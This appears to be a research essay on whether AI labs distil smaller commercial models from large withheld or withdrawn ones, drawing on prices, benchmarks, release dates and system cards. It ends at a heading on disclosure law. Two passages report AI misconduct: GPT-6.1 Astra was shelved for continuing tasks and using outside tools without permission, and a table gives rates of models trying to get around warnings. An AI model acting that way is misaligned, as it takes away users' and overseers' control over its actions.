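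The claim that 3.5 Opus taught the upgraded Sonnet comes from SemiAnalysis alone. Lee and Romero repeated it but had no independent information. It is plausible, since a lab that already has a large model can use it as a teacher at little extra cost. But nobody at Anthropic has confirmed it, and Amodei may have denied it. SemiAnalysis also doesn't estimate how much of Sonnet's improvement came from Opus rather than from user data or better reinforcement learning.

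SemiAnalysis doesn't claim that 3.5 Opus was much more capable than the Sonnet that Anthropic sold. Its explanation for why Anthropic didn't release Opus is most plausible if the two models were similarly capable, because few customers would then have paid several times as much for Opus.

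## The short public life of GPT-4.5

Unlike Claude 3.5 Opus, OpenAI's large model Orion was available for outsiders to test. Bloomberg's sources had called it a disappointment in November 2024. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped selling it to developers less than five months later. The company explained why it withdrew the model, and published its prices and a comparison with the smaller model it recommended instead. OpenAI has said much less about whether GPT-4.5 taught any later models.

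### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), describes a "research preview" of the company's largest model so far. OpenAI had improved it mainly by pretraining it with more data and computing power. Unlike o1 and o3-mini, which the company was already selling, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. Kahn (2025) wrote in *Fortune* the same day, in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, that the model, code-named Orion, already lagged behind competitors.

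OpenAI gave no parameter count for GPT-4.5. An interviewer on the podcast Latent Space later described it as ten times the size of GPT-4, but other accounts apply the factor of ten to pretraining compute. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, so a lab that uses ten times the compute to scale both equally gets a model only about 3.2 times as large. The training run was too big for one site, and Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to train across several clusters of machines.

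GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) compares these prices with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. A request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 30 cents with GPT-4.5 and 1.25 cents with GPT-4o.

OpenAI warned developers from the first day that, because GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run, the company was "evaluating whether to continue serving it in the API long-term". It asked customers who found the model uniquely valuable to say so, and announced its decision 46 days later.

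| Date | What OpenAI did | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Released GPT-4.5 to developers and to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro subscribers | 0 |
| 14 April 2025 | Launched GPT-4.1 and announced that GPT-4.5 would leave the API | 46 |
| 14 July 2025 | Removed GPT-4.5 from the API | 137 |
| 28 May 2026 | Announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT | 455 |
| 27 June 2026 | Date set for its retirement from ChatGPT | 485 |

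OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, gives the API dates and names GPT-4.1 as the replacement. Under the rules now on that page, generally available models get at least six months' notice, while a preview may get as little as two weeks. GPT-4.5 was still a preview when OpenAI withdrew it, and developers had three months to switch.

Many developers seem to have missed the April notice. When OpenAI sent a reminder in June, developers reacted with disappointment and confusion, and one asked what the model had been for, according to VentureBeat (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.5 would remain in ChatGPT.

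GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for almost another year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list its ChatGPT dates and show that its replacement, GPT-4.1, joined ChatGPT in May 2025 and left in February 2026. GPT-4.5 remained for more than four months after that, although by the end only paying users could reach it, through a settings menu.

### OpenAI's reasons

In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025), OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4.5 from the API because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, so the request that cost 30 cents with GPT-4.5 now cost one cent. In May 2026 the company attributed GPT-4.5's retirement from ChatGPT to limited usage and its wish to serve newer models better.

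People often add that OpenAI wanted its chips back. Summify, an automatic summary site, mentions an intention to reclaim GPUs in its summary of Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025), a podcast interview with two OpenAI researchers, but doesn't quote anyone. The earliest statement from OpenAI is in the launch announcement, where it says it has to "balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". A later reminder to developers repeats this almost word for word. This amounts to wanting the chips back, since chips that serve GPT-4.5 can't also train or test its successor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers, so competition for chips inside the company was probably fierce.

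Timothy B. Lee thought a lab with a much better model would charge a high price for it. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5, charging 15 times as much for output as it did for GPT-4o. It still withdrew the model, even though several customers offered to pay more. One explanation is that the price deterred so many users that the machines running the model were partly idle. Another is that OpenAI could earn more, or do more useful research, by using the same chips for something else. OpenAI hasn't published the usage figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

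Cost explains only part of the withdrawal. OpenAI still had to keep GPT-4.5 loaded on some machines for ChatGPT, so closing the API saved only the capacity that developers were using. The company may have expected that use to grow as businesses built products on the model, making a later withdrawal harder. An analyst quoted by TechTarget thought OpenAI might be short of computing power and directing it to the services that earned the most direct revenue. He also said such a quick withdrawal was confusing for large companies. OpenAI doesn't mention copying by rivals in any of these notices.

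### How good the replacement was

OpenAI published scores for both models, so they can be compared much better than was possible for Behemoth or Claude 3.5 Opus. The percentages below are from the GPT-4.1 announcement. OpenAI-MRCR tests whether a model can find the right one of several similar passages in a long text, COLLIE tests writing under fixed constraints, and Graphwalks tests following links through a network.

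| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2 | 54.6 | 38.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.1 | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, 128,000 tokens | 31.9 | 57.2 | 38.5 |
| MMLU | 85.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 29.2 | 49.1 | 54.0 |
| COLLIE | 50.2 | 65.8 | 72.3 |
| Graphwalks, finding parent nodes | 35.4 | 58.0 | 72.6 |

The announcement's full tables give scores for both models on 24 lines. GPT-4.5 is ahead on 16 of them, GPT-4.1 on 7, and they tie on one. But six of GPT-4.5's leads are smaller than one point, and GPT-4.1's leads include programming, the work that developers were most likely to pay for. (OpenAI's text gives GPT-4.1's lead on SWE-bench Verified as 26.6 points, but the scores in its table differ by 16.6.) "Improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" fairly describes these results. GPT-4.1 was not simply the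 better model, and OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass, a research lead on GPT-4.1, said in the Latent Space interview that it didn't beat GPT-4.5 on every test.

The announcement also leaves out recall of rare facts, which should improve a great deal with model size. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5 percent at launch, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no SimpleQA score for GPT-4.1, so the published comparison may well overstate how well GPT-4.1 replaces GPT-4.5.

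In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users praised GPT-4.5's ability to understand what a person wanted from a long, complicated prompt. One used it to mark pupils' physics and mathematics answers in an encouraging tone. The same user found that it kept to the existing design of a large program, while other models invented their own. In another user's private benchmarks, GPT-4.1 ranked above GPT-4o but far below GPT-4.5.

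Most people who post in a thread about a model's removal liked the model, so their posts are a poor guide to the average customer's opinion. But OpenAI's own testers also preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the category. When OpenAI announced the withdrawal, it promised to carry the model's creativity, writing quality, humour and nuance into future models.

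GPT-4.5 faced stronger competitors than GPT-4.1 in mathematics and programming. In OpenAI's launch table, o3-mini scored 87.3 percent on AIME 2024. Anthropic had reported 49.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified for its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nicknamed Claude 3.6 Sonnet, whose output cost a tenth as much as GPT-4.5's. That score was 11 points above GPT-4.5's, a large gap even though the two companies' test conditions differed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes that OpenAI saw its large model's coding as "a big disaster" for this reason. This is an outsider's guess, but the scores make it believable.

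GPT-4.5, like Claude 3.5 Opus, may have been about as good as its size predicted and still poor value. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models to estimate how scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend, given ten times GPT-4's compute. The comparison is rough because the trend comes from another company's models.

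### Whether GPT-4.5 was a teacher

OpenAI does not seem to have publicly named GPT-4.5 as the teacher of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or any other model. It came closest when the interviewer asked Pokrass whether GPT-4.1 was a distillation of GPT-4.5. She said that OpenAI always uses various research techniques, that distillation is "really meaningful, especially for the small models", and that her team had "pulled out some of the things that made four point five really good", such as instruction following.

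That could easily describe distillation. OpenAI might have had GPT-4.5 write or grade answers for GPT-4.1 to train on. Or it might have reused the human-written examples and reward models it had built for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 would then have gained the same strengths without learning from the larger model. On the hard instruction-following test, GPT-4.1 made up 80 percent of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and either explanation would predict a result like that.

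Pokrass said that the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano had new pretraining runs, while the full-size GPT-4.1 had only a new "mid-train", in which a developer trains an existing pretrained model further on selected data before the final stages of training. So GPT-4.5 could have supplied soft targets for all of the full-size model's pretraining only if it had already done so for the earlier model it was built on. It could have supplied them for mini and nano, and Pokrass thought distillation mattered most for small models like these. But the full-size GPT-4.1 or a reasoning model could also have taught them. In mathematics, o3-mini would have been a much better teacher than GPT-4.5.

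Two other pieces of evidence are less relevant than they look. In OpenAI's API documentation, *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists "Distillation: Not supported" among features for customers, such as streaming, so the line has no bearing on how OpenAI trained its own models. It does mean that OpenAI, unlike Amazon with Nova Premier, wasn't marketing its large model as a teacher. A user in the forum thread also wrote that OpenAI had been giving away $75 of tokens a day to collect developers' prompts and the model's good outputs. If so, the public release may have given OpenAI useful training examples, but this is one customer's account of the company's motive, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trained another model on the data.

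OpenAI did disclose teaching in the opposite direction, saying at launch that it had developed techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models" and that these had improved GPT-4.5's steerability, understanding of nuance and natural conversation. GPT-4.5 was therefore a student under the broad definition of distillation. OpenAI did not name the smaller models or specify the kind of data, which could have been written answers or judgements of GPT-4.5's own answers. One attraction of such a method is its lower cost, since a lab can run a small model many times, keep its best outputs, and use the expensive model only for the final training.

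### Why GPT-5 probably took less computing

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, less than a month after GPT-4.5 left the API. It looks like a student of GPT-4.5 because it is smaller and better and arrived so soon afterward. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require a teacher.

OpenAI had historically trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, and Epoch calls the exact numbers uncertain.

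The argument depends on post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason. Labs used to spend around 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, researchers found ways to spend much more on post-training and get a good return. Epoch estimates that tripling post-training compute at that point helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, as Epoch supposes for illustration, tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million for a similar gain.

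Epoch also estimates that the new methods let a lab cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. A model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of better post-training, or $22 million in total, could match the $202 million one. These are round figures, and the saving depends on the test. It would presumably be smaller on SimpleQA than on AIME, because training a model to reason doesn't teach it facts it lacks.

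OpenAI had said at launch that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch attributes this to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and a lot of specially prepared problems, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023. In Epoch's view, OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

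Epoch estimates, partly from projections, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. OpenAI spent more of the budget on working out how to train a model and less on making the final one large. Epoch expected this shift to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. One estimate it cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million of post-training in Epoch's example would become $200 million in eight months, and tripling it again would cost at least as much as tripling the pretraining.

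In this analysis, Epoch discusses distillation only as a possibility. It doubts that serving costs were the main reason for GPT-5's modest training run, since OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it. It also asks whether a model's training compute should include that of a larger model that wrote its training data. In its example, counting all of GPT-4.5's training toward GPT-5 would raise GPT-5's cost from $22 million to $224 million, slightly more than GPT-4.5's own. An undisclosed teacher model could therefore reverse the finding that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch has no evidence that there was one.

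### The four claims applied to GPT-4.5

The first two claims in the usual story are true of GPT-4.5, though OpenAI sold the larger model before withdrawing it. The company said publicly that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o. When it ended developers' access to the model through the API, it cited cost and named a cheaper substitute, although GPT-4.5 was better than the substitute at several things.

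The third claim is plausible for GPT-4.1, given what Pokrass said, and weaker for GPT-5, where the only evidence is the order of events. If Bloomberg's sources were right, OpenAI had finished a first round of training on Orion by September 2024, so it had seven months to use the model on GPT-4.1 and eleven to use it on GPT-5. It would be a little surprising if a lab with such a model never had it write or grade any training data. That is a reason to expect some teaching, but it doesn't show how much the students gained.

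Whether the fourth claim holds depends on the task. GPT-4.5 knew more than GPT-4o, and many users thought it understood them better than GPT-4.1 did, but it was worse than GPT-4.1 at fixing software and far worse than o3-mini at contest mathematics. When OpenAI withdrew it from developers in July 2025, GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model but not its best for most of what developers were paying for.

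## What the prices and release order of 2026 models show

Within a year of OpenAI closing developers' access to GPT-4.5, labs were selling expensive flagship models again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sold one in 2026, then followed it with a cheaper model that nearly matched it. That sequence alone doesn't show that the labs used the expensive model to train the cheaper one. The labs publish prices but not model sizes, so even the assumption that the expensive model is larger depends on indirect evidence.

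### Mythos, Fable and Opus

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable 5, which passes requests on some dangerous topics to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The cheaper Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 followed in July and September.

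| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million tokens, input / output | Who could use it | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Not on general sale | Selected partners | Far ahead of Opus 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | $10 / $50 | Vetted users | Modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | $10 / $50 | Anyone | Same weights as Mythos 5 |
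| Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 / $25 | Anyone | Ahead of Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 / $20 | Anyone | 1,846 on GDPval-AA, against 1,735 for Fable 5.1 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 / $40 | Anyone | 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, against 62.3 for Opus 5.5 |

The count for Opus 5 comes from *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), which also reports that Anthropic states in the system card that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Both can be true, because a count of wins gives a short coding test the same weight as a long project, and Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with task length and complexity. Students in the distillation experiments also did worst on long work, but so do small models trained without a teacher.

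Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1, a large-model update only a few weeks older, by 111 points on GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional work from 44 occupations. The scores in the table come from Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. If they work like chess ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 65 percent of direct comparisons with Fable 5.1. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, describes the new model as better and cheaper than the old flagship. The flagship line moved ahead again in November, according to the scores in The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. Nearly all of these figures are Anthropic's own.

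### Astra and Sol

OpenAI began selling its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September, first to a limited set of organisations, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. A few weeks later, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of its mid-priced model. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises "near-Astra intelligence" at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's $10 and $50.

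The claim holds up better for some kinds of work than for others. Sol matched Astra on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering in real codebases, according to the OpenAI figures in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, it beat the previous Sol by 7 points and finished 2.1 points behind Astra, closing about 77 percent of the previous Sol's gap to Astra. On a test of scientific work, it more than doubled the previous Sol's score, but Astra still led with 68.1 percent.

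Between the two releases, OpenAI decided not to sell a third model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends reports that in internal tests it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits users had set. It sometimes continued a task or used outside tools without permission.

In 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to the usual story about hidden teachers. OpenAI believed this flagship was more capable at complex work than anything it sold, but kept it back and released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. However, OpenAI had planned to sell Astra and withheld it because of its behaviour. If Astra had taught Sol, one might also expect Sol to have picked up the fault, but Sol was much better than its predecessor at keeping to safety restrictions. This is only weak evidence against teaching, since OpenAI could have filtered out the bad examples.

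Digital Trends does not report what happened to the shelved model. OpenAI could have kept training the same base model, used it to generate training data for other models, or dropped it. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the company released new versions of Astra and Sol together on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra may be the shelved model after more training, but the version number is not evidence of that.

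Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) puts Sol within 0.5 points of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. It also reports OpenAI's remark that many of its employees use Sol as their default model, though they presumably have unrestricted access to Astra.

### Argon, Carbon and Neon

Google released its models in even quicker succession. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners in September and to developers and businesses worldwide in mid-October (CNA, *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*). It put a more capable model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on general sale on 10 November, nearly two weeks after announcing it and opening it to vetted security specialists (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

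Later that month Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, which sits below Carbon in the range. Google claims Neon matches or beats Carbon in overall quality, is 60 percent cheaper and runs three times as fast, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*. Since Google has said that it distils its Flash models, Neon is more likely than Opus 5 or Sol to have been distilled from a larger model. But nobody outside Google knows whether Neon counts as Flash-sized or, if it was distilled, whether Carbon was its teacher.

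CNA reports that by September 2026 Google had also dropped a large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, from its release plan, though its chief executive had promised it for June. Mint mentions a 3.5 Flash-Lite model, from Google's smallest line. The case resembles that of Claude 3.5 Opus and is hard to interpret. Google might have trained 3.5 Pro and used it to teach smaller models of its generation, or the model might have been too poor to be worth selling or copying.

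### What Anthropic says about data from other models

System cards, in which developers describe a model's training and safety tests, are the natural place to look for a confirmed teacher. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was trained on public web text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". The card that Anthropic (2026) published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains the same phrase.

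By the broad definition of distillation, this makes Anthropic's most expensive models students. The company says Mythos Preview's abilities went substantially beyond those of any model it had trained before, so any Anthropic models that generated its training data were probably weaker. OpenAI disclosed that it also used data from weaker models to train GPT-4.5.

Outsiders can learn very little else from the phrase. It could cover a few million tokens or several trillion. The other models might have written worked solutions to hard problems or only tidied up web pages, and Anthropic doesn't name them or say who built them. The phrase would not cover a model that only graded answers, because grading does not generate training data in the ordinary sense.

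So even if Anthropic used the same words about Opus 5, readers could not conclude that Fable 5 was the source. The claim that Anthropic distilled Opus 5 from Fable 5 is unconfirmed, and the evidence for it has to come from what outsiders can observe.

### Price

The simplest sign is that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which suggests a smaller model. A price $P$ covers the cost $c$ of producing a token plus a profit margin $m$, as a share of the price, so $c = P(1-m)$. For two models,

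$$\frac{c_1}{c_2} = \frac{P_1}{P_2} \cdot \frac{1-m_1}{1-m_2}$$

Fable 5's price is twice that of Opus 5. If Anthropic earns a margin of 70 percent on Fable 5 and 50 percent on Opus 5, Fable 5 costs 1.2 times as much to run. If the margins are swapped, it costs 3.3 times as much. A buyer who sees only the prices cannot tell these cases apart, and running cost is itself a loose guide to a model's size.

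The list prices seem to reflect competition more than engineering. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both went on sale at $10 and $50, and in November both companies cut their prices to $8 and $40, eight days apart. Two models with different designs from different companies are very unlikely to have cost the same to run on both dates. Google launched Argon at $2 and $10, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, and announced that the price would double after 30 November, though the model would be no larger.

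Prices for cached input complicate the comparison further. Companies charge less for text that the model has recently processed, because they can reuse stored results. If the gap between two models' prices reflected their sizes, one might expect a similar gap between their cached prices. The figures for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* and Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and the ratios are calculated from the published prices.

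| Expensive model and cheaper one | Ratio of output prices | Ratio of cached-input prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 4 |

Serving cached input uses memory and data transfer more than arithmetic, so the two ratios need not agree. But they shouldn't vary this erratically if either one measured model size. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the cached input price from $1 to $0.25 and kept the other token prices the same.

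The cost of a whole task is no better, because models differ in how much they write. On the science test, Sol cost OpenAI's testers $5.47 per task and Astra $23.80, a ratio of 4.4. On OSWorld the ratio was about 7. In Buntz's trial on a language task, Opus 5 cost less per output token than GPT-5.6 Sol under batch pricing but at least 21 percent more per unit of work, because it wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

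In 2024, Ege Erdil estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their prices and generation speeds, with a margin of error of a factor of two. The prices of Fable 5 and Opus 5 also differ by a factor of two, so the gap between them is as large as his margin of error.

If price did track size, however, OpenAI would have had a much stronger financial reason to distil Astra into Sol than Anthropic had to distil Fable 5 into Opus 5. In the earlier cost example, a student half the size of an existing teacher had to serve 62 trillion tokens before the savings covered the cost of making it. With a teacher five times the student's size, the same formula gives about 16 trillion.

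### Generation speed

A small model can generate text faster because the chips read fewer parameters from memory for each token. If a group of chips can read 20 trillion bytes a second, and a model uses 100 billion parameters per token at one byte each, it can generate at most 200 tokens a second for one user. The same model could approach 400 if it were spread over twice as many chips or stored in half as many bits. Serving fewer users at once also speeds up each user's output.

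Anthropic openly sells faster output at a higher price. The Decoder reports a fast mode for Opus 5 that writes 2.5 times as quickly at double the price, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes the same option for Fable 5.2, at $16 and $80. Estimating Opus 5's size from its speed would make the fast version seem less than half as big as the ordinary one, while estimating it from price would make it seem twice as big.

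Standard speeds change between versions too. Opus 5.5 writes over 30 percent faster than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have made both models smaller, but newer chips or better software could also explain the gains. The evidence for a smaller model is strongest for Neon, which is three times as fast as Carbon and 60 percent cheaper. Even if Neon is smaller, that would not show how Google trained it.

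### Release order

A teacher must exist before its student finishes training, so dates can rule out some candidates. They don't rule out Fable 5 or the earlier Mythos model as a teacher for Opus 5. Fable 5 went on sale only 45 days before Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff had been using an early Mythos Preview for five months by then.

Outsiders had much less time than Anthropic to distil Fable 5. On 22 July the White House accused a Chinese lab of having covertly distilled Fable 5. Buntz cites Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who told TechCrunch that straight distillation could not have produced such a strong model because Fable had been public only since 1 July. Export controls had shut off foreign access three days after the launch in June. Anthropic could start on Opus 5 long before anyone could buy Fable 5, so Hancock's objection doesn't apply to it.

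Five months is also plenty of time to improve training methods and collect new data. *Opus 5.5来了！性能赶超Fable，成本低至40%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), puts Opus 5.5's knowledge cutoff at June 2026. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so Opus 5.5 must have had some training material that Fable 5 lacked. Newer practice problems probably matter more for a coding test than a few months of newer web text, but a company that updated one is likely to have updated the other.

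The scores on FrontierSWE v2, a test of long software projects, show the two lines overtaking each other. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 56.3 percent, so with the figures already quoted the sequence runs:

- Fable 5.1, early September: 56.3
- Opus 5.5, late September: 62.3
- Fable 5.2, November: 69.9

If Fable 5.1's slightly earlier release is a sign that it taught Opus 5.5, then by the same reasoning Opus 5.5 taught Fable 5.2. Perhaps it did, given what Anthropic says about data from other models. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic kept improving its training methods and applied the improvements to each new model. A student can outperform its teacher, but when the cheaper model scores 6 points higher, something other than imitation must have contributed.

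Competitors also affect release dates. The Decoder presents Opus 5 as a response to price pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese models. 凤凰网 cites a Reuters report, published three days before Opus 5.5 appeared, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model earlier than planned because Astra was winning back business customers. When a company rushes a release to meet a rival, the date does not show when or how training began. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two models side by side, so that launch has no release order to interpret.

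### Factual recall

Recall of obscure facts is a better guide to a model's size than price is, because a model needs parameters to store facts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 scored 40 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, 7 points more than the previous leader. Most of the gain came from knowing more answers rather than guessing less. Among open models, whose sizes are public, accuracy on this test rises strongly with size, so Fable 5 may be larger than any model Anthropic had sold before.

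If Opus 5 matches Fable 5 at programming but does much worse on obscure facts, that is evidence that Opus 5 is the smaller model. It would not show that Fable 5 taught Opus 5, because distillation on programming problems and reinforcement learning on the same problems without a teacher both produce this pattern.

### Shared style and behaviour

Models from one company usually sound alike, which may explain why users sometimes say that a small model sounds like the large one. Anthropic gave both Mythos Preview and Fable 5 further training towards the values in its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, and it has good reason to use the same document and much of the same data for Opus.

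Mythos 5 and Opus 5 may also have shared a fault, which would be more interesting than a shared tone. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's written reasoning as denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models, and Digital Trends mentions feedback that Opus 5's answers were sometimes hard to follow. Opus 5 might have become harder to follow because it was trained on the larger model's reasoning. But both models probably went through a lot of reinforcement learning, which can push any model towards private shorthand because it rewards correct answers, not readable ones. The later versions of both lines write more clearly, which again suggests that Anthropic changes how it trains the whole family.

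OpenAI's safety tests allow the same kind of comparison. They measured how often each model failed a stress test while using a computer and how often it tried to get around a warning.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use stress test, failure rate | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 87% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% | 87% |

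GPT-6.1 Sol closed most of the gap with Astra in both conduct and skill. Training Sol on Astra's answers could easily have this effect, but so could the safety training OpenAI had already developed for Astra. These results are probably the most suggestive indirect sign that Sol learned from Astra, but they can't distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a Sol trained without Astra's outputs, but it has no commercial reason to use computing power on one.

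### Large models on sale

In 2026 labs sold their largest models, although much of the hidden-teacher argument of late 2024 had assumed they would find these models more useful for training than for selling. Anthropic released Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, even though it scored just 5.7 percent higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, a third of what GPT-4.5 had cost, so the price a lab needed to charge had apparently fallen.

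The 2026 releases suggest that a lab can sell a large model and also use it to teach smaller ones. Anthropic sold Fable 5 despite concern about copying, and added software to look for attempts to distil the model. It strengthened that software for Fable 5.2.

The companies rationed access. *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that, at Fable 5's launch, subscribers could use it without spending usage credits only until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge them for what they used. A chip shortage would explain this plan, but so would an ordinary free trial. In July, Opus 5 was the most capable model on the cheaper Claude Pro subscription. By November, any shortage had eased enough for Anthropic to include Fable 5.2 in every paid plan.

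According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's Plus subscribers could use Astra for work and coding tasks but not in ordinary chat, where OpenAI reserved it for some subscribers on more expensive plans. Google limited Carbon in its consumer app to subscribers who paid at least $99.99 a month, but also offered it to developers and businesses, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). One would expect these restrictions from companies that want revenue from a model that is expensive to run.

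Anthropic suggests using Opus 5.5 for daily work, with the larger Fable 5.2 as an "advisor" on the harder parts, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The large model then helps the small one while the customer's job is running, and the customer pays for both.

Two models that year, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, fit the older pattern of labs holding back large models, but only for a time. Both companies cited risk as the reason, and within about two months each was selling a newer flagship. A lab could have an even larger model that it has never announced, and price lists wouldn't show it. But anyone who claims this about 2026 has to explain why the lab would hide that model while selling Fable 5, Astra or Carbon to any paying customer.

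## What the law makes developers disclose about models they do not sell

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to tell the public about a teacher model it keeps to itself. California officials should receive some confidential information about the risks of such a model, and New York officials should too from 2027. In the EU, whether a developer must report such a model depends on how officials read a single line of guidance.

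We can test the same example against all three. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a teacher with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and never sells it. It then trains a student with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and sells it. By the $6ND$ rule, the teacher could have 1 trillion active parameters and the student 100 billion, with each trained on about 33 trillion tokens.

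### California

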